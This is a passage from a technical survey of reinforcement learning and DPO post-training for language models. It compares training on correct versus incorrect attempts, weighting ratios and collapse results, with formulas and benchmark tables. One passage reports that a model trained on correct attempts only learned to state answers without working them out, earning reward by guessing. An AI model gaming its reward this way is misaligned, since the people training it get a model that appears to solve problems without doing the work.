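These results describe stability, not whether the end point is good. Moving past the positive data helps if the direction away from the negative data leads to better answers. In Huo and colleagues' experiments, reward rises and then falls as the ratio grows. The result also depends on when training stops. With a ratio of 0.6, the probability of the answer in the table passes through 0.8 on its way to 1, so a short run at a high ratio can produce the same model as a long run at a ratio of 0.25. The theorem also doesn't model the parameters that answers share in a real network. A wrong solution often has most of its text in common with a correct one, so penalizing it also lowers the probability of the shared text.

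### The end point of DPO

DPO weights the preferred and rejected answers in a pair equally, so its ratio is always 1. With fixed coefficients, the model would drift endlessly, which may be why Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate without the scaling factor. That factor shrinks for pairs the model already orders correctly, so training can still converge if the data also contains the same two answers in the opposite order, because the two kinds of pair eventually balance.

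Pan and colleagues derive the point of balance. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of preferred examples and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected examples. Assuming that each pair consists of independent draws from the two distributions, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

For example, a prompt might have a good, a middling and a bad answer, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The answers' frequencies are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 among the preferred examples, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06.

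The good and bad answers alone show how this works. With independent draws, the good answer is preferred to the bad one in $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ of pairs, and the bad one to the good one in $0.3 \times 0.1 = 3\%$. The good answer is therefore preferred in 77% of the pairs that contain both, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts that same percentage. This takes a gap of $\log(0.10/0.03) \approx 1.2$ in the implicit reward $\hat r$. Since $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the log-odds of the good answer over the bad one must rise by $1.2/0.5 = 2.4$, which multiplies the odds by 11. The reference model gave the two answers equal probability, so the trained model makes the good one 11 times as likely as the bad one.

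The example contradicts Pan and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the formula, that the quality of the preferred examples fundamentally limits DPO. Only 20% of the preferred examples are good, a smaller share than among the reference model's answers, yet the trained model gives the good answer 62% of the time. If the answers are scored 2, 1 and 0, the preferred examples average 0.9, the reference model 1.0 and the trained model 1.56. The model improves because the good answer is twice as common among the preferred examples as among the rejected ones.

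Pan and colleagues support their reading with the case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected examples come from the reference model. The formula then reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO only reproduces the preferred examples. With the same preferred examples, other sources of rejected examples give quite different results, as the next table shows. All the DPO rows use $\beta = 0.5$.

| Training | Good | Middling | Bad |
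|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred examples only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DPO, rejected examples as above | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| DPO, rejected examples from the reference model | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| DPO, rejected examples from the current model | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Fixed weights with $\rho = 0.5$, rejected examples as above | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

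When the rejected examples come from the reference model, the good answer is rarer among the preferred examples than among the rejected ones, so DPO lowers its probability further than fine-tuning would. The probability of the good answer ranges from 0.13 to 0.62 across the DPO rows, even though the preferred examples are the same in all of them.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the quality of rejected examples often matters little, because two sets of rejected examples can give nearly the same result if they differ only on answers that are rare among the preferred examples. That is correct under the formula, but the sets in the table don't meet this condition.

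The last row applies Huo and colleagues' formula to the same data. This fixed-weight formula adds the difference between the two frequencies, which is 0.1 for both the good and the middling answer. DPO's result depends on the ratio of the frequencies, which is 2 for the good answer and 1.25 for the middling one. Even at $\rho = 0.6$, where the bad answer reaches zero, Huo and colleagues' formula gives the good answer only 0.35. Two methods that use the same examples with balanced or nearly balanced weights can therefore favour different answers.

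### When the preferred examples do set a limit

Drawing rejected examples from the current model changes the result because the rejected data then change as the model changes. Pan and colleagues show that for small $\beta$, this version of DPO approximates supervised fine-tuning on the preferred examples, with a weak pull towards the reference model. The scaling factor is then close to one half for every pair, so the rejected examples drop out of the leading term by the on-policy identity.

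Substituting the current model for $\pi_l$ in their formula also gives the resting point:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_w(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the preferred examples and the reference model, with 91% of the weight on the preferred examples when $\beta = 0.1$. Here the quality of the preferred examples does limit the model, which cannot surpass them by learning what to avoid. A study that refreshes the rejected examples and one that keeps them fixed could therefore disagree about the value of negative updates, even though both use DPO.

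Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the problem from the other end. They take the preferred examples to be ordinary samples from the reference model and ask which rejected examples would lead DPO to a chosen target $\pi^*$. The answer is

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Substituting this into Pan and colleagues' formula gives exactly the target, so the two derivations agree. Suppose the target probabilities for the three answers above are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, these answers should appear among the rejected examples with frequencies of about 0.18, 0.39 and 0.44. The preferred examples are no better than what the model already writes, so all the improvement comes from pairing them with worse ones. Geng and colleagues' pairs of weak answers rely on the same kind of contrast.

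Won and colleagues tested the result on small softmax models, with random reference logits and a target that was either sharper or flatter than the reference. DPO converged to the target, while the four other preference losses ended up further from it. The test confirms the algebra but doesn't provide a practical training method, because computing the ideal rejected examples requires the target probabilities that training is supposed to find.

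### How far the DPO formula applies

In real preference data, the preferred and rejected answers are rarely drawn independently, because a judge usually compares two answers from the same model and labels the better one as preferred. Suppose the reference model above supplies pairs of different answers, and the judge favours good over middling by 2 to 1, middling over bad by 2 to 1, and good over bad by 4 to 1. These preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the original DPO derivation gives the exact optimum, with probabilities of 0.72 for good, 0.24 for middling and 0.04 for bad. The formula based on separate frequencies gives 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02, which gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size.

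The formula also requires the same answers to appear both as preferred and as rejected. Long answers almost never repeat, so in a real dataset nearly every answer appears once, either as preferred or rejected. The ratio is then infinite or zero, and the loss can keep falling as the gap in each pair grows without limit. An end point can exist only because the network treats similar answers alike, so answers with shared features act as repeats. The formula contains no measure of similarity between answers, so it can't predict which features the network will use.

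Small values of $\beta$ make the optimum both more extreme and harder to reach. Pan and colleagues put common settings between 0.03 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises each frequency ratio to the tenth power, which gives the good answer in the example a probability of 99%. It also amplifies chance differences, so an answer that happens to appear 12 times as preferred and 10 times as rejected gains a factor of 6 over one that appears equally often in both roles. The log-odds between the good and bad answers would have to move by 12, compared with 2.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, and training for one or two passes over the data may stop well short of that. An experiment that stops early can therefore show strong dependence on the preferred examples even where the optimum would depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected examples.

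### Losing good answers without noise or stale data

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a good answer can almost disappear even when training uses fresh answers, which avoid the problems of reused data, and exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. They call this coverage collapse. Coverage here means the average number of samples needed to see a best answer, so for one prompt it is 1 divided by the total probability of the best answers.

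The proof uses a prompt with one best answer (reward 1), a runner-up that is nearly as good (reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, for a small number $\varepsilon$) and many worthless answers (reward 0). The starting model gives the best answer a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and spreads the remaining half evenly over at least $1/\varepsilon$ worthless answers. Training uses REINFORCE with a learning rate of at most 0.2.

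With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the runner-up has a reward of 0.997 and the average reward starts at 0.499. Both the runner-up and the best answer are well above average, so both logits rise. But each logit moves in proportion to its answer's probability, so the runner-up's rises by 0.166 per unit step and the best answer's by only 0.084. The runner-up's lead grows, and it grows faster as it widens. Once the worthless answers have almost no probability left, the average reward is close to 0.997 and the best answer's advantage is at most 0.003. The best answer then gets almost no update, because this small advantage is multiplied by a probability that is now tiny.

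The theorem puts numbers on the collapse. If training is ever to reach and stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, it must first pass through a point where coverage exceeds $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this means that the best answer falls from 17% to below 0.3%, while the average reward rises at every step. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, recovery takes at least

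$$\frac{2}{315\,\alpha}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$$

steps, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. That is more than $10^{25}$ steps at the highest rate the theorem allows. With a penalty, the guaranteed minimum is much lower, about 680 steps in this case, though it still grows exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A strong penalty would protect the best answer, but it would also keep the model too close to its starting point to reach the target reward.

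The baseline has no effect because the gradients are exact and the answers are freshly sampled, so the collapse doesn't depend on which answers count as negative. It happens because policy gradients scale each logit change by the answer's current probability.

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference model to the current model at regular intervals, with a strong penalty for moving away from it. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, each stage changes the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on their rewards, so an answer's low current probability no longer slows its rise. In their example, an easier prompt has two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8, plus 100 worthless answers, and the best answer starts with probability 1/16. Ordinary REINFORCE with a fixed reference first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. With a penalty thirty times stronger,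 training took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10.

How serious the collapse is depends on how much more reward the best answer earns than the runner-up. In the theorem's example with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the model stuck on the runner-up loses only 0.3% of the possible reward. On the easier prompt, which has a larger gap of 0.2, the delay is thousands of steps rather than an astronomical number.

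The construction also relies on graded rewards. With a checker that marks answers 1 or 0, the average reward on a prompt equals the total probability of its correct answers, so one can't rise while the other falls. The probability of an individual correct answer can still fall. In the four-answer example from the previous section, the correct answers start at 0.30 and 0.05. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the rarer one first rises to about 0.056, then falls to 0.009 by the time total success reaches 99%, and keeps falling towards zero. Pass@k on that prompt doesn't drop, because the model almost always succeeds. But the model loses a second way of solving the problem, which could matter if only that method works on harder problems.

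Huang and colleagues suggest that DPO on fresh pairs with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, because it has the same optimum as the penalised objective in the theorem. This is plausible but unproven, since the theorem is about the path to the optimum, and training on two losses with the same optimum can follow different paths. Their proof that resets work also covers a narrower setting than ordinary training. It assumes a model that adjusts only the weights on frozen features and treats each answer as a single unit. In a full network, training on other prompts could restore a lost answer's probability or lower it further.

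## Experiments that train on only correct or only incorrect attempts

When a model trains on its own fresh answers, rewarding only the correct ones gives the same update, on average, as penalising only the incorrect ones. Real training differs from this ideal case in several ways, and researchers can see how much the differences matter by training on only correct or only incorrect attempts.

Zhu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues each tested training on only correct attempts and training on only incorrect ones. Zhu's group found that penalizing incorrect attempts was nearly sufficient, while Tang's group found that both kinds of attempts were necessary. Xiong and colleagues ran only the correct-only experiment. All three groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, but their set-ups otherwise differed.

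| | Zhu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other base models | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Training problems | 7,500 from MATH | DAPO-Math | About 860,000 from Numina-Math |
| Attempts per problem | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Updates per batch of answers | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Main metric | Pass@1 to pass@256 | Training reward, accuracy, pass@32 | Accuracy averaged over 16 attempts |
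| Problems where every attempt fails | Negative-only runs keep them | The two-sided comparison run skips them | RAFT skips them; a separate test removes them from REINFORCE |
| Reward scaling in one-sided runs | None | Same objective as Zhu and colleagues | None |

For comparison, Tang and colleagues also trained on correct and incorrect attempts together, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before clipping stops the update, skips problems whose attempts all earn the same reward, and drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues had to switch off reward normalisation when they trained on only correct or only incorrect attempts. If a batch contains only correct attempts, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean would make every reward zero and leave nothing to learn from.

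The three groups' results mostly agree on the one model they all tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tang and colleagues found that training on only correct or only incorrect attempts improved this model, though less than training on both. The damage they reported occurred in the other two models they tested.

### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems. Their comparison runs included GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the baseline.

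| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
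| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Positive-only and negative-only training score about the same at pass@1, with positive-only training scoring best on two of the three tests. The large difference is at high $k$. On MATH, positive-only training falls below the base model from $k = 4$ onwards and ends 5.7 points behind it, while the model trained only on incorrect attempts can still solve every problem the base model could solve in 256 attempts.

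The high-$k$ differences on the other two tests are much less reliable than the MATH result because they are based on very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the gap between negative-only training and GRPO at pass@256 is just one problem. Zhu and colleagues drew exactly 256 answers per problem, so at $k = 256$ the estimator has no extra samples to average over.

Xiong and colleagues measured only average accuracy, the metric on which positive-only training does well. They compared RAFT with RAFT++, which adds importance sampling and clipping, and with several methods that train on both correct and incorrect attempts. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

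| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (positive-only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (positive-only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ achieves 99% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 95% on Llama. It beats plain REINFORCE on both models. REINFORCE uses the same correct attempts but also penalises the incorrect ones, so adding penalties without filtering or a baseline made the result worse.

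These results fit Zhu and colleagues' pass@1 results, where positive-only training is two points behind GRPO on MATH and slightly ahead on the other tests. The apparent conflict between the two papers comes largely from the choice of $k$ in pass@$k$. *EAPO* (2026) reports that in open-ended question answering, too, whether positive-only or negative-only training does better depends on the metric.

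Evaluation settings also affect how large the gains look. Before further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 63.2 on MATH in Zhu and colleagues' tests but 41.3 on a 500-problem subset in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more than the 1.0 that Xiong and colleagues used. Training that only makes likely tokens more likely would therefore raise the score much more under Xiong and colleagues' settings.

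### Why positive-only training loses diversity

Both groups saw entropy fall quickly in positive-only runs. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, negative-only training kept entropy near the base model's level, and GRPO and PPO fell in between. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed at around iteration 100, once its entropy was low, and then fell behind. Decugis and colleagues found that entropy collapses faster when the ratio of positive to negative weight is higher.

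Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why penalties preserve diversity. One is that penalties redistribute probability towards alternatives the model already favours, though this holds only when the penalised token is itself likely. Another is that a penalty barely changes the logit of a near-certain token, so a wrong answer's ordinary grammar and notation should survive. *ResRL* (2026) disputes this, arguing that penalties on wrong answers also lower the probability of valid text that correct answers share. The risk is greatest for shared phrases that are common but not near-certain.

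Their third reason, that penalties stop when the mistakes stop, seems the most useful. Once a model always solves a problem, a negative-only run no longer updates on it, while a positive-only run with a reward of +1 continues. These updates average to zero by the on-policy identity, but each one still raises the probability of whichever correct solution the model sampled. Chance imbalances can therefore build up over many updates and move the model towards a single way of solving the problem. Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account: the positive-only run had the highest share of problems with eight correct attempts out of eight, so it made the most updates on problems it was already solving.

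Raising the upper clipping limit can also reduce the diversity loss in positive-only training, without negative updates. Xiong and colleagues raised the limit in RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28 on Llama, which lets unlikely tokens in correct attempts gain more probability per batch. Entropy stabilised, and reward improved later in training. Some of the diversity loss therefore comes from clipping.

The failure was more severe on Qwen3-4B. This model can write out long reasoning before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off to see whether training would restore the ability. With the mode on, the model scores 94.5 on MATH at pass@1. With it off, negative-only training reached 94.0 and GRPO reached 93.9, but positive-only training brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving, which would not easily uncover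 a better behaviour that the model rarely shows.

### Runs that break down

Tang and colleagues' other two models did much worse when trained on only correct or only incorrect attempts. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a Qwen model that had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Both kinds of training reduced its accuracy, which kept falling as training went on. Positive-only training shortened its answers, and negative-only training lengthened them. Negative-only training led to lower accuracy than positive-only training on the training problems but higher accuracy on the validation problems, so it damaged general ability less.

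Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without that preparation, failed in two distinct ways:

- **Positive-only training** made the reward drop sharply and then recover. The model had learned to state an answer without working it out, and enough of these guesses were right to earn reward.
- **Negative-only training** made the reward fluctuate without lasting progress, and the output eventually turned into garbled characters.

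Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appear. YSS and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when they penalised only likely tokens. Garbled text also complicates Tang and colleagues' finding that negative-only training "discovers" the most new reasoning, because they measured discovery as the share of short word sequences that had not appeared in earlier attempts, and nonsense also scores highly on that measure.

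The identity rules out the average step on fresh answers as the cause, because positive-only training would then have produced garbled text too. Stale data may be the cause. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, so by the last one the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers, while Zhu and colleagues made only four updates per batch. Training length may also matter. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, which means 4,800 updates if each step processes one batch. Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training deteriorates when it continues for hundreds of updates, so the two papers disagree less about long runs than their titles suggest. Neither group varied either factor on its own while training on only correct or only incorrect answers.

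A third possible explanation is that reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with a fast inference engine and compute updates with a separate training engine, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that negative updates widen this difference, and that giving them more weight widens it further. Answers that look on-policy then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, so the identity no longer holds exactly.

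*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports another collapse. One run scored 28.8, while an otherwise similar run with a different weighting schedule scored 40.6. The paper attributes the collapse to late training, when part of the data supplied only penalties. But the comparison changed the schedule rather than the penalties themselves, so it supports that explanation only indirectly.

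Keeping a small reward for correct attempts seems to prevent these failures. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE weights each correct attempt at 0.1 and each incorrect attempt at −1, and it did not deteriorate in their long runs. In their final comparison, Tang and colleagues tested it on the same two models that one-sided training had damaged. It averaged 45.3 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 60.9 on the distilled model, compared with 44.1 and 60.1 for DAPO.

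On fresh answers, Weighted-REINFORCE takes the same average step as negative-only training, only 10% longer. Its advantage must therefore come from effects that the average doesn't capture. For a success rate $p$, its negative-to-positive ratio is $10(1-p)/p$, which is about 6 when 63% of attempts are correct and drops below 1 when more than 91% are. Huo and colleagues analyzed training on reused data and found a stable end point only for ratios below 1. Unlike negative-only training, Weighted-REINFORCE reaches that range on problems the model has nearly mastered.

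### The effect of the success rate

Under the identity, one side can also give a much noisier step than the other, depending on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the gradients of individual attempts are all about equally long, which is reasonable for long solutions but not for the two-answer case in which Dayan showed that heavy penalties reduce noise. The noise in a positive-only run then comes from the share $p$ of attempts that succeed, and the noise in a negative-only run comes from the share $1-p$ that fail. Both runs have the same average step, so a negative-only run needs about $(1-p)/p$ times as many attempts as a positive-only run to estimate it equally well.

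Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63% on MATH in Zhu and colleagues' tests. At that success rate, this factor is 0.6, and penalties give the less noisy estimate. The factor rises to 66 when the success rate is 1.5%.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, then repeated the runs with either the correct or the incorrect attempts masked out and everything else unchanged. The tasks included mathematics and SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles that both models almost always failed before training.

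| Model and test | Base | DAPO | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, training on only correct or only incorrect attempts recovers most of DAPO's gain for Qwen and more than half of it for Llama. On the puzzles, models learn a good deal from correct attempts alone but nothing from incorrect attempts alone. Ruling out one of countless wrong answers gives a model little information about what a right one looks like.

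Masking also left DAPO's group scaling in place, which made the problem worse. On a puzzle with a 1.5% success rate, that scaling weights a success by about 8 and a failure by about 0.12. The negative-only run therefore learned mainly from puzzles that were already easier.

Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already well suited to the task, and they classify Llama as poorly suited to mathematics. Their results table doesn't fit that classification, since negative-only training raised Llama's MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DAPO. Llama's initial success rate explains the gain better, because it starts at 32.5%, far above the 1% or so where penalties fail. Negative-only training also kept entropy high on the puzzles while accuracy stayed near zero, so high entropy alone is a poor sign of useful exploration.

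This account cannot explain why the distilled model got worse under either kind of training. That model already solves many problems, so penalties should have given it a clean signal.

### Problems on which every attempt fails

Noise is worst when every attempt in a group fails. To find out why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues trained Llama with several versions of REINFORCE. Removing problems on which all four attempts failed increased training reward the most. Removing problems on which all four succeeded helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores problems on which every attempt fails. Their method Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of problems from REINFORCE and matches GRPO's scores.

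One of the variants tested fits this conclusion badly. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives zero weight to every problem whose attempts all fail or all succeed, so it filters out the same problems as Reinforce-Rej. Yet this variant moved the model further from its starting point without improving the reward. If filtering were the whole explanation, the variant should have helped. Recentring the rewards on the remaining problems may have done as much harm as the filtering did good, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

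The harm from problems on which every attempt fails should also depend on how common they are. A model with Llama's average success rate of 13% fails all four attempts on at least 57% of problems, and these problems account for at least 65% of all failures. Zhu and colleagues also kept such problems in their negative-only runs, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails eight attempts in a row on only about 12% of MATH problems, which account for roughly a third of its failures. These estimates use test scores rather than training data, but they suggest why penalizing failures without filtering out these problems could work in one study and do harm in the other.

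*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested whether problem selection explains GRPO's lead of 8.2 percentage points over rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which, like RAFT, trains only on correct attempts. Restricting the fine-tuning run to problems with both correct and incorrect attempts was expected to close most of this gap, but its score fell by 2.7 points. Evaluations of the same run on two machines differed by about as much.

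Filtering in advance made no detectable difference to GRPO either, because GRPO already gets no learning signal from groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. The share of such groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. These results show that positive-only training can trail GRPO by more than it did in Xiong and colleagues' tests, where the gap was at most 0.8 points for RAFT++ and 4.0 for plain RAFT, and that better problem selection doesn't fix this. They don't refute Xiong and colleagues, since positive-only training gets no examples from an all-failed problem anyway.

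Hard problems are still worth keeping in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) restricted updates to problems with no observed success and raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the higher the success rate, the larger the drop. The two findings are compatible if hard problems help through their first rare successes and hurt when failures are penalised before any success appears.

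Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, applied this kind of filtering to negative-only training. Their method, NOPO, changes the penalty in two ways:

- **By problem.** It multiplies the penalties in a group by the share of attempts that passed the checker, so an all-failed problem has no effect. This is the same weight that subtracting the group mean would give each failure.
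- **By answer.** It weakens the penalty as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty starts at full strength and fades towards zero, much like the tapering that Huo and colleagues proposed.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with checkers that catch some errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. For code, the checker ran only the public tests. Of the Qwen3-4B programs it accepted, 21% were wrong on the programming benchmark CodeContests and 65% were wrong on another, TACO. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

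| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

This extends Zhu and colleagues' high-$k$ result to programming, with a larger effect. At $k = 512$, GRPO scores slightly below the base model, while NOPO scores almost 16 points above it on CodeContests. But at pass@1, GRPO is far ahead on CodeContests, and both negative-heavy methods fall below the base model on one of the two benchmarks. NOPO is therefore a better choice than GRPO for a user who can test hundreds of programs, but not for one who needs the first attempt to be correct.

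The ablation compared NOPO with plain negative-only training and with a version that kept the fading penalty but weighted all problems equally. NOPO beat both on the training benchmark and on three others, so the weighting helps. But the weighting reduces penalties on every hard problem, so the gain may not come only from problems where every attempt failed.

Xu and colleagues argue for negative-only training mainly because rewarding accepted answers also rewards wrong answers that the checker mistakenly accepts. The identity weakens this argument for fresh answers. It applies to every answer the checker accepts, right or wrong, so penalising rejected answers raises the total probability of accepted ones, including the wrong ones, as much as rewarding them would. GRPO's strong pass@1 scores also suggest that the false positives did limited damage. NOPO's advantage more likely comes from the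 weighting of problems and the fading penalty.

### Weights between the extremes

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both correct and incorrect attempts and varied the advantage multipliers that set their relative weight. More positive weight made the training reward rise faster and shortened the answers, while more negative weight kept entropy higher and made the reward rise more slowly. Validation results were best when the multiplier for correct attempts was half that for incorrect ones. Group scaling starts from equal total weights, so the total negative weight was then twice the positive weight.

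Only the ratio between the multipliers mattered. Doubling the positive weight gave nearly the same training curves as halving the negative weight. This is expected with AdamW, the optimiser used, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any overall change of scale.

The multipliers also change which problems count most, even on fresh answers. With group scaling and a negative multiplier of 2, the average step on a problem with success rate $p$ has a weight of $(1+p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 3.7 at a success rate of 10% and 6.3 at 90%, whereas equal multipliers give 3.3 in both cases. The best setting in the sweep therefore shifted training towards problems the model usually solved. Its success may come partly from this shift, and a sweep that held each problem's total weight fixed could test this.

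The token-level experiments changed the weights of only a fifth of the tokens, those with the highest or lowest probability. In correct attempts, extra weight on likely tokens lowered entropy, and extra weight on unlikely tokens raised it. In incorrect attempts, the effects were reversed. YSS and colleagues' formula predicts the direction of all four effects, which Tang and colleagues found while keeping all the other updates.

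Heavier penalties on tokens at low-entropy positions made entropy fall faster, even though most tokens at those positions are likely ones. This is probably because penalizing a near-certain token has hardly any effect, so the heavier penalties mainly affect the occasional unlikely token, which makes the distribution even more peaked.

Tang and colleagues used these findings to design a method called A3PO. It doubles the weight on the least likely fifth of tokens in correct attempts and the most likely fifth in incorrect ones. The weights then return to normal over 200 steps to limit the mismatch between the two engines. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.4 across five benchmarks when trained with A3PO, compared with 37.4 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 36.3 for DAPO. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which probably inflates all three scores.

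Their ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base is a rare direct comparison of correct and incorrect attempts. The full method, which gives extra weight to tokens that keep entropy up in both kinds of attempt, averaged 53.2 on three mathematics tests. Removing the extra weight from either kind alone lowered the average to 50.8, so the two contributed equally under this weighting. Removing it from both lowered the average to 48.3.

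A model can also train on only one kind of attempt first and on both later. Zhu and colleagues suggested negative-only training as a warm-up, and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a modified version. It removes the question from the model's input when penalising a failed solution, so the update acts on the solution text alone. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B wrote 6.5 times as many passages of reflection as before training. If the warm-up went on too long, the answers became so long that they hindered further training. Switching to ordinary GRPO before that point gave an average of 57.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.8 for GRPO from the start. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 58.5 and 57.0. Removing the question in positive-only training degraded performance.

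## Experiments that vary the ratio during reinforcement learning

When Tang and colleagues changed the weight on incorrect attempts, they also changed which problems the model learned most from. Most experiments that tune the balance between correct and incorrect attempts also change more than one thing, because a single formula sets that balance, the focus on easy or hard problems, and the size of each step. Decugis and colleagues tried to vary these three one at a time, in long training runs on programming problems.

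### Separating balance from difficulty and scale

Decugis and colleagues call the total weight on correct attempts the positive mass and the total weight on incorrect attempts the negative mass. If the success rate is $p$, the failure rate is $q = 1-p$, and correct and incorrect attempts have coefficients $w_S$ and $-w_F$, the masses are $m_S = p\,w_S$ and $m_F = q\,w_F$. Methods can differ in the ratio of the two masses, in the success rate at which the masses peak, and in their overall size. Changing the overall size acts like changing the learning rate.

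The table applies this to three methods, with masses averaged per attempt. The pass@8 rule rewards a correct attempt only if the other seven attempts in its group fail.

| Method | Masses | Positive and negative mass at 10% success | At 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | $pq$ and $pq$ | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.09 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | $0.1p$ and $q$ | 0.01 and 0.90 | 0.09 and 0.10 |
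| Pass@8 rule | $pq^7$ and 0 | 0.05 and 0 | Almost 0 and 0 |

Weighted-REINFORCE favours penalties heavily on the hard problem and hardly at all on the easy one. The pass@8 rule drops all penalties, ignores easy problems and takes very small steps. Decugis and colleagues found that its gradients were 0.04 times the size of the mean baseline's, so they needed a learning rate 27 times higher for a fair comparison. At the same learning rate, methods with larger gradients lost entropy faster, whatever their balance between rewards and penalties.

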